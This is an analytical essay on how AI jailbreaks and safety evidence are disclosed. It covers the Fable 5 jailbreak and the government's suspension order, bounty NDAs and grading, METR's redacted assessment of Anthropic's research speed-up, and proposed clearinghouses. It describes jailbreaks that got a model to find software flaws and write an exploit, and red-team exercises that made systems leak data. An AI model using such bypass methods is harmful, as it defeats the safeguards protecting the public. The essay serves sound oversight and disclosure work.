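| Anthropic | From Amazon | Gave a copy to Katie Moussouris | Whether it worked, and whether other models could do the same |
| US officials | From Amazon | Ordered the controls; Anthropic says they gave it only verbal evidence | They could have tested the live model, but the published accounts describe no such test before the order |
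| Moussouris | From Anthropic | Published her opinion of it | Whether the results would help an attacker |
| Other security experts | They hadn't read it | Signed an open letter | What other models could do |

Amazon seems to have been free to tell anyone, although its contracts with Anthropic aren't public. A participant in either weapons bounty would apparently have needed the developer's consent to make the same call to the Treasury, and few participants could have reached the Treasury secretary even with that consent.

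Anthropic was also free to seek a second opinion, and it chose Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who now runs the consultancy Luta Security. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, which made her account valuable but hard to check. She also appeared on the podcast Security Conversations, which included a segment on why nobody had published the paper.

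Consulting Moussouris may have inflamed the dispute, according to an unnamed source in an Axios report that Kahn relays. The source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat." She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, so her expertise shouldn't have been in doubt there. But Anthropic had picked her and had a great deal to lose. Either side would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer both had accepted before the dispute.

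Moussouris publicly described the technique about two weeks before Anthropic announced its fix, and before the public knew much about the evidence. This probably did little harm, because nobody could use Fable 5 at the time.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to Moussouris, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and previously known.

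Anthropic found that weaker models could spot the same flaws. It also tried eight other models on the single exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models, and all eight could reproduce it. Moussouris thought the behaviour was ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for the people who protect software.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter that made a similar case. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", was addressed to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to Cairncross, according to SC Media. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, and that taking these models away from defenders while Chinese models improve is dangerous. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according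 to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Except for Moussouris, the signatories apparently hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is weak evidence about what the report contained. It is better evidence about what other models can do, since many of the signatories use those models at work.

The administration's best argument was about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic had said that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, and only the safeguards made Fable 5 different. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could have found the same flaws, because someone who got past the safeguards once might do it again and gain abilities that only Mythos has.

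That worry is reasonable, but Amazon's report doesn't seem to have supported it very well. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon wasn't claiming to have made Fable 5 find every flaw in a large program. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. A narrow jailbreak is a reason to look for wider ones, but testers can do that while the model stays online.

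Anthropic's handling of the report is open to criticism too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic later blocked the technique, so a fix was possible, but it took up to 18 days after the order, and Anthropic couldn't have built it in 90 minutes. The fix also caused extra refusals, which was roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

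### What Anthropic promised the government

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also said it would share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently, and show the government its reports on malicious users before publishing them. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it offered officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and help from Anthropic staff during the tests.

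These promises would have helped in June, because officials could have compared Amazon's report with Anthropic's own analysis and tests. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, presumably using its draft severity scale, and it promised to act quickly without setting a deadline. It also didn't promise to tell the finder that it had passed the report on, so a finder who thinks Anthropic has underrated a jailbreak can't know whether any official has heard about it.

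On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a wider set of safety commitments that is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

### The clearinghouse in the June executive order

Anthropic also agreed to take part in a new federal clearinghouse. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the NSA and other agencies, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones people find, and help distribute patches.

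Members of Congress had asked for something similar in May. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they told Cairncross that existing processes couldn't cope with the number of flaws AI was finding. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Moussouris was sceptical of it in her post "All that Glitters is Not Patched".

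Section 2(d) covers software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a bank's software, Gold Eagle can help the bank's supplier fix it, but the order doesn't require anyone to submit the jailbreak or share it with other AI developers. Jailbreaks for biological weapons are even further from Gold Eagle's remit. Gold Eagle is also part of the government, so it lacks the independence a jailbreak clearinghouse would need for people to trust it with reports that embarrass a developer or an agency.

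The same order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, under suitable nondisclosure terms. It said this part did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require its approval for two models. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the department's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it used powers that weren't designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

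### How developers warn one another

A jailbreak reported to one developer may also work on another's models. The main formal channel for warning other developers is an agreement that Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

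In principle, the agreement could get around the worst effect of the bounty NDAs. A biologist who finds a jailbreak in OpenAI's programme may be barred from telling Anthropic that it also works on Claude. OpenAI could pass on the warning, but she has no way to find out whether it did. xAI and the Chinese developers weren't members when the agreement was signed, so it didn't cover some of the models that are easiest to jailbreak.

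The public knows very little about how members use the agreement. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, but press accounts describe direct contact between the companies and calls to officials, with no role for the Forum. Amazon only needed to reach one company, and already worked closely with it, so this doesn't mean the agreement failed. A jailbreak that worked on four members' models at once would be a better test, but if one has occurred, the companies have handled it in private.

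Developers can also look for problems in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results on the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Two companies can do this when both are willing, but it is less clear that either would tell the other about a dangerous jailbreak in the week before the other's product launch.

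### The cryptography findings of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the government first when they found weaknesses that neither could fix. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

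Anthropic seems willing to publish findings when nobody's systems are in danger and to go to officials when they might be. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

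There were good reasons to tell the government about the December findings before the public. The weaknesses are in mathematics that many companies use, so no single company could patch them. The remedy is to move to the newer standards, which organisations can start doing without knowing how the attack works. The NSA can press the operators of sensitive government systems to move, and on 2 December it advised them to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Publishing the method would have helped anyone who had been collecting encrypted data hoping to read it later.

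A jailbreak of a hosted model is close to the opposite case, because the model's developer can fix it alone and needs the full details to do so. Officials can only press the developer to repair the classifier or order the model offline, and in June such an order took the tool away from defenders as well.

Even so, the secrecy around the cryptography findings left an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Some confused the secret findings with the paper that Anthropic had already published. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that on the same day as the NSA's advisory, three government bodies, including the NSA, said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".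 Readers had no details to help them reconcile the urgent warning with the reassurance.

Some of the secret came out in hints. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed and couldn't give all the details, but that people should assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. This gave his customers practical advice, but it also helped anyone searching for the weakness decide where to look.

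According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose while investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. The companies and the government released their calmer joint statement three days after the NSA's advisory. Releasing it with the advisory could have prevented some of the confusion without revealing more about the attack.

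The companies also acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". They didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but two teams reaching this kind of result within a few months suggests that others may too. Telling officials first gives people a chance to respond before that happens, but nobody knows how long they have, and the warning helps only if they act on it.

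### The case for and against each first recipient

Telling the **developer** first is usually right because the developer can fix the problem soonest and can search its records for other people who have used the same jailbreak. But the developer also has reasons to play down or ignore the report. A finder who sets a date for telling someone else keeps most of the benefit of telling the developer first. In the Fable 5 case, at most two days passed, which was too little time to show whether Anthropic would have fixed the jailbreak without pressure.

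The **government** should be told first when the developer can't fix the problem, or when people outside the company need protection before they can safely be told why. Officials may also know about threats that neither the finder nor the developer can see. If attackers are already using a jailbreak to cause serious harm, the finder should tell the government and the developer at the same time. Telling officials can go wrong, as it did in the June case, when they acted within about a day on a report that few people had read and issued an order that reached well beyond the reported problem. Developers may now be more reluctant to let outsiders test their models if one narrow finding can take a product off the market.

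Governments also have their own interests. The NSA protects American systems but also collects foreign intelligence, and keeping a weakness secret can help it collect more. A foreign finder may hesitate to tell the US government first if its response might cut off the finder's country. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations called for a transparent and consistent process between the leading developers and US officials, and warned against leaving allies out of it.

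**Rivals** need to know when a jailbreak works on their models, and they have the expertise to use the warning. But telling only an unaffected rival does nothing for safety. Every extra recipient could also leak the working attack, and a competitor could use the report to damage the company it concerns. The finder should first check which models are affected, if the rules allow it, and then tell the developers of all of them on the same day.

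The **public** should be told first about very few jailbreaks. Earlier publication makes sense when the technique gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get, as Anthropic and Moussouris both argued about Fable 5. It also makes sense when a developer has ignored repeated reports, though even then the finder can begin with a warning that leaves out the working attack. Customers could respond to the warning by changing suppliers or adding their own checks. Those steps wouldn't protect them from a jailbreak that unlocks help with a biological weapon, and a finder ignored by the developer would do better to take it to a government institute with specialists who can assess the model's answers.

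## Can outsiders check a developer's safety claims when evidence is withheld?

Most people who rely on a developer's safety claims will never read a transcript or see a working attack. They need someone independent to examine the evidence for them, and that person must be free to report a conclusion the developer dislikes. They also need to see enough of the evidence to judge whether the conclusion is right. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 did well on the first two requirements and badly on the third.

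### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to test each one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

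The team also saw measurements from training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems as an important limitation of the assessment.

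METR concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

| What METR estimated | Result | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
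| Overall speed-up | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR | Little, because the judgement also rests on redacted evidence |
| Growth of the index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The calculation in part, but not the scores of unreleased models |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times | As above |
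| The same growth with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | As above |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Very little, since METR calls it a guess |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the third row is wider because it also reflects the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so a reader with only the index would have to treat anything from almost no speed-up to nearly a tripling as plausible. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence the reader can't see.

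### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top, the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had cut.

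Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from getting faster. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Readers learned that METR had found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but they can't judge how well METR searched for one. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

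This evidence concerned the speed of research, so a fear of spreading attack methods doesn't explain the redactions. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason, because anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has grounds not to help other companies speed up.

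This argument is troubling because it gets stronger as the evidence gets more important. If Anthropic had found a method that tripled the speed of its research, rivals would badly want the details, and so would anyone trying to estimate how much time is left to prepare. The argument also applies only to readers who could use the information to build models or might pass it to someone who could.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title sent that day, asked for a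 confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in private.

Byrne has the stronger argument in this exchange, since MPs don't train AI models. But Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, because parliamentary privilege would protect an MP who revealed the material in a debate, and no NDA could change that. White didn't make this argument or say whether Anthropic would show the evidence to anyone else in government.

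### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic said in its public risk report of 14 August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

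Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its own best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But the company had removed from the public version the doubt that readers needed to see how close the threshold was. Spotting the omission required both versions, which METR had, and METR was free to publish what it found. This is good evidence that an evaluator with private access can tell the public what a developer left out, although METR did so twelve weeks after the report.

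An evaluator who reviews only a report's redactions could still miss a lot, because the company can leave evidence out from the start. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February report. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public saw only in summary, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest.

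### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Claims about jailbreaks are harder to check than claims about research speed, because the evidence includes working attacks that few people should have. Anthropic reported that bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. It added a caveat about the UK AI Security Institute, which by December 2025 had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

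Even if Anthropic's figure is exactly right, 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak proves little about how rare such jailbreaks are. Suppose they turn up at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of testing. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000λ), which stays above 5% unless λ is greater than about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 334 hours. The result therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a model that ten equally skilled attackers could expect to break in a week of full-time work. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but ruling out anything faster than one jailbreak every 3,340 hours would take about 10,000 hours of testing without a success.

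The calculation also counts all hours equally. An hour from a specialist who has already broken three other models is a stronger test than an hour from a newcomer, but readers don't know how many of each took part. They also can't check how many testers came close to succeeding, and an NDA may stop the testers from telling them.

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts results on X, has publicly claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the claim is disputed. Pliny is free to talk, but a screenshot of a dangerous-looking answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate, how many attempts it took, or whether the same technique works on other requests. Posting the working attack would let anyone test it, but also use it.

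Both claims could be true. A jailbreak that unlocks two or three kinds of request is a real failure of the safeguards without being universal, as Amazon's was. But readers can't tell whether the two sides disagree about what happened or only about what to call it. Pliny's reputation depends on breaking models and Anthropic's on protecting them, so neither should be the final judge of its own claims.

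The institute could settle some disputes of this kind if it had the model and published the result. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, presumably this one. On 3 December, Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The report and Elmore's answer could both be true if the institute tests most leading models but not all of them. Elmore didn't list the models, so the public can't tell which ones went untested.

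Sometimes the developer itself doesn't know that its safety claims are wrong. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk that its models would help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". During those eleven months, anyone who relied on Anthropic's account of its safeguards was misinformed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleased that the company had disclosed so much it could have kept quiet, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can only presume this, because a company that hid its worst mistake could publish the same report.

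### When the developer sets the pass mark

A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on what counts as one, and the weapons bounties keep their grading criteria private.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, asks bounty participants to get useful answers to ten questions about dangerous pathogens. Its graders give each answer up to ten points for accuracy, and an answer needs eight to pass. One participant's jailbreak gets answers to all ten questions, but three score only seven. Alder pays her a small reward for a partial success and tells the public that nobody found a universal jailbreak. If the pass mark had been seven, Alder would have had to announce that she had found one, based on the same transcripts.

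Alder may have chosen eight for a good reason, perhaps because its biologists think an answer scoring seven contains an error that would ruin the experiment. But a reader who doesn't know the pass mark can't ask whether that is right, and the participant can't show her answers to another biologist. Alder could also lower the mark next year and truthfully report more jailbreaks, or raise it and report fewer, while its safeguards stayed the same.

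Developers have a reason to keep some grading criteria private. To mark an answer about a pathogen, a grader needs to know what a correct answer contains, so the full rubric may be nearly as dangerous as the answer. But disclosing the pass mark, the number of questions, and the number of people who fell just short wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Customers could then tell whether "no universal jailbreak" meant that attackers made no progress or that they nearly succeeded.

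### The American exercise that nobody published

Governments also withhold evidence, and not always at a developer's request. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Teams attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a product designed to block attacks on other models. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking personal data or helping with cyberattacks.

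NIST had a finished report on the exercise but didn't publish it. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that it was one of several AI documents the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The participants had also tried out NIST's guidance on AI risk and found some of its categories too vague to be useful. Other testers could have learned from that finding without seeing any of the prompts.

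This exercise easily met the first requirement, because the testers were independent and saw everything for themselves. It failed the other two, but not because of trade secrets or, if *Wired*'s sources are right, concerns about attackers. Moving evidence from a company to a public body doesn't help readers if the body's leaders have their own reasons not to publish it. Still, one unpublished report from the end of an administration doesn't prove that government testing is unreliable.

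### What private access makes possible

Developers and evaluators can reasonably reply that if evaluators had insisted on publishing everything, companies would have shown them much less, and the public would now know less too. Anthropic had no legal duty to give METR access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get it at all.

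The assessment supports this view. Scores for unreleased models, which public testing could not have produced, made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump in ability and then returned to its old pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

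A trustworthy summary can be enough for many purposes. Investors rely on an auditor's short opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. Most readers of METR's assessment couldn't interpret raw training data, and "about twice as fast, with a lot of uncertainty" is probably all someone needs to decide whether to take the subject seriously.

Auditors are subject to checks that METR is not. They follow common standards, investors can sometimes sue them, and in the US a public board inspects their working papers when they audit listed companies. METR's readers can rely on its good reputation and track record, but they have no way to find out whether it made a mistake.

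METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A summary works best when the evidence points clearly one way, because any competent expert would then summarise it the same way. Here, a second group of experts might have weighed the evidence differently. A legislator deciding whether to limit AI-driven research would want to know whether they would, but can't learn this from the public version. Mowshowitz, who defends the bargain, thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

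### How independent is METR?

Anthropic decides whether METR gets access again, and METR has admitted that its relationships with companies influence which redactions it contests. After a 2025 review of Anthropic's work, METR conceded that its methods at the time wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game them. Critics can also point to Anthropic's control over what METR published. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a September summary about Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could then edit. The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, under terms that predated its new programme for evaluators.

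| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September summary on Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, plus a few of METR's own tests over ten business days | It could review and edit the draft | METR approved the final wording |
| October review on misalignment | The internal version of the August report and nothing else | It could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, some minor changes, and the same conclusions |
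| November assessment of research speed | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | It could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence is missing |

METR's first answer to its critics is that it discloses these terms. It also takes no payment for this work and, in the November assessment, had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Its best answer is that it has published criticisms of Anthropic that a captured evaluator is unlikely to have published. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. It objected in particular to the staff survey, because the sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about the overall risk. In November it said publicly that Anthropic could have described its speed-up more informatively in August, and that the company's models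 might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

The disclosures are also useful. In its earlier report on four companies, METR could say that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. By comparing that notice with the November one, readers can tell that they should be more cautious about the November report, even though they don't know what either report leaves out.

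The October review is less reassuring than it looks, because a vetoed review would never have been published. Anthropic, to its credit, didn't use its veto and made no redactions. But readers can't tell from the published reviews of that period how often an evaluator's unwelcome findings survived. The November terms are better in this respect, because the public learned of the redactions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't add much independent support either. White wrote that the company broadly agrees with the November conclusions, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of them matched his own. People at Anthropic know the evidence better than anyone, so they are best placed to notice if METR misread the redacted parts. But a company can have reasons to welcome a worrying finding. The news that AI has doubled the pace of research is both alarming and good advertising for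 a company that sells AI, and Anthropic's chief executive had already been warning about AI that builds AI.

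## Which arrangements would contain dangerous material and still let outsiders check?

METR got better terms from Anthropic during 2026 because Anthropic chose to offer them, and most people who find jailbreaks have had no such offer. Several groups want to replace these private bargains with a set procedure, so that everyone knows in advance who receives a finding, when secrecy ends and who settles disputes. Three invented cases help to test their proposals:

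- **The one-week jailbreak.** A student finds a universal jailbreak that gets Alder's model to help with biological weapons. She reports it on day 0, and Alder blocks it on day 7.
- **The shared jailbreak.** Her prompt also works on models from Cedar and a third developer, Dogwood. Alder blocks it on day 7, Cedar needs until day 60, and Dogwood never replies.
- **The unfixable ability.** Birch tests Alder's model under contract and records a transcript in which the model coaches a novice through a difficult laboratory step in growing a dangerous virus. Vaccine researchers ask for the same help, and no safeguard can reliably tell them apart from an attacker. Alder could only withdraw the model.

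### Four changes developers could make now

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four measures that need no new institution. The most important is a narrower NDA. It would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but the person who found a jailbreak could describe the work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period without one. The finder could also notify governments and report the jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

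Under such an NDA, the student could announce on day 7 that she had found a universal biology jailbreak in Alder's model and that Alder had taken a week to fix it. The weapons bounties now require the developer's consent for a statement like that.

The wording has a gap when a jailbreak is shared between models. Alder's fix comes 53 days before Cedar's, so attackers would learn from an announcement on day 7 that there is something worth trying on other models. Counting from the last fix would be safer, with a final date so that Dogwood can't keep the student quiet forever by doing nothing.

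A narrower NDA helps less with the unfixable ability. Birch could warn a government without having to show that anyone had broken the law. But a public statement that Alder's model can help with this virus would partly advertise that ability, however long Birch waited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote the new terms for programmes that recruit people to attack models, so Alder would also have to add them to its testing contracts.

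The second measure is to publish grading criteria detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak counts as highly severe. Where developers do their own grading, finders should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to count the decision in its published statistics so that outsiders could see how often this happened.

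The third measure is to keep reporting channels for both weapons and hacking open all year, instead of for a month or two at a time. OpenAI partly did this in July 2026 when it made its biology bounty continuous, though only for people it accepts.

Finally, developers would routinely share jailbreaks and the data and methods they use to block them, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement that allows this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use it. Regular sharing could get the student's jailbreak from Alder to Cedar without her help, but it wouldn't help Dogwood's users if Dogwood weren't a member.

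### A body between finders and developers

All four measures leave the developer in charge of the channel. In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give that job to an independent clearinghouse, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A finder submits a jailbreak, proves their identity and signs a narrow NDA.
2. The clearinghouse grades the jailbreak against criteria that all the leading developers have helped to write. Outside specialists check the dangerous answers.
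3. The clearinghouse notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows a reasonable time for a fix. It also helps developers share fixes, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. When the embargo ends, the finder can publish with credit and receives a bounty, which the developers fund. The clearinghouse publishes statistics on how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take.

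This would help most with the shared jailbreak. The student would submit it once, it would reach all three developers at the same time, and Dogwood couldn't extend the embargo by staying silent. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many days an embargo should last or who would hear a developer's objection to the date, and Alder and the student could easily disagree about both.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* had already proposed a similar body, called a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that it would receive standard flaw reports. Each report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and specify the policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also include how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer, which a screenshot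 can't show.

The center would pass each report to government agencies and to the companies that could help fix the flaw, including app makers and the sites that host models. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it, so a developer that needed more time would have to persuade the center. In April 2025, the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

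A government could run the process instead. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that CAISI and the NSA receive jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. The agencies would grade each jailbreak on how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it keeps working through long conversations and automated tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. Depending on the grade, the response could range from a patch to cutting off public access.

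The agencies could test Dogwood's public model without waiting for Dogwood to answer, and they could call on people with security clearances. But public disclosure would also need their approval, so the student might face a government veto instead of the developer's. The June order against Fable 5 showed that officials may take strong action on thin evidence, though CNAS wants a standing process partly to prevent that from happening again.

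The main question about the unfixable ability is who can prepare for it. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak unlocks cyberattacks, the government could help strengthen the likely targets. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would share early warnings about dangerous abilities themselves among AI developers, US agencies and other companies. In Birch's case, those companies might include firms that make DNA to order, which could screen their orders more carefully without seeing the transcript.

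### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Part of what is needed already exists. On 1 July 2026, researchers from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and other institutions released FLARE-AI, a free website for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing reporting systems (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

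The finder answers between six and 30 questions on the FLARE-AI website and gets a report in a standard machine-readable format. The website suggests recipients, such as developers, government agencies and AI incident databases, and the finder chooses among them. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves. They don't have to identify themselves, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. It doesn't accept reports that involve child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and instead directs people to the proper authorities.

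CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that CERT/CC specialists will review a report submitted this way and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also publish a note and give the flaw a number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

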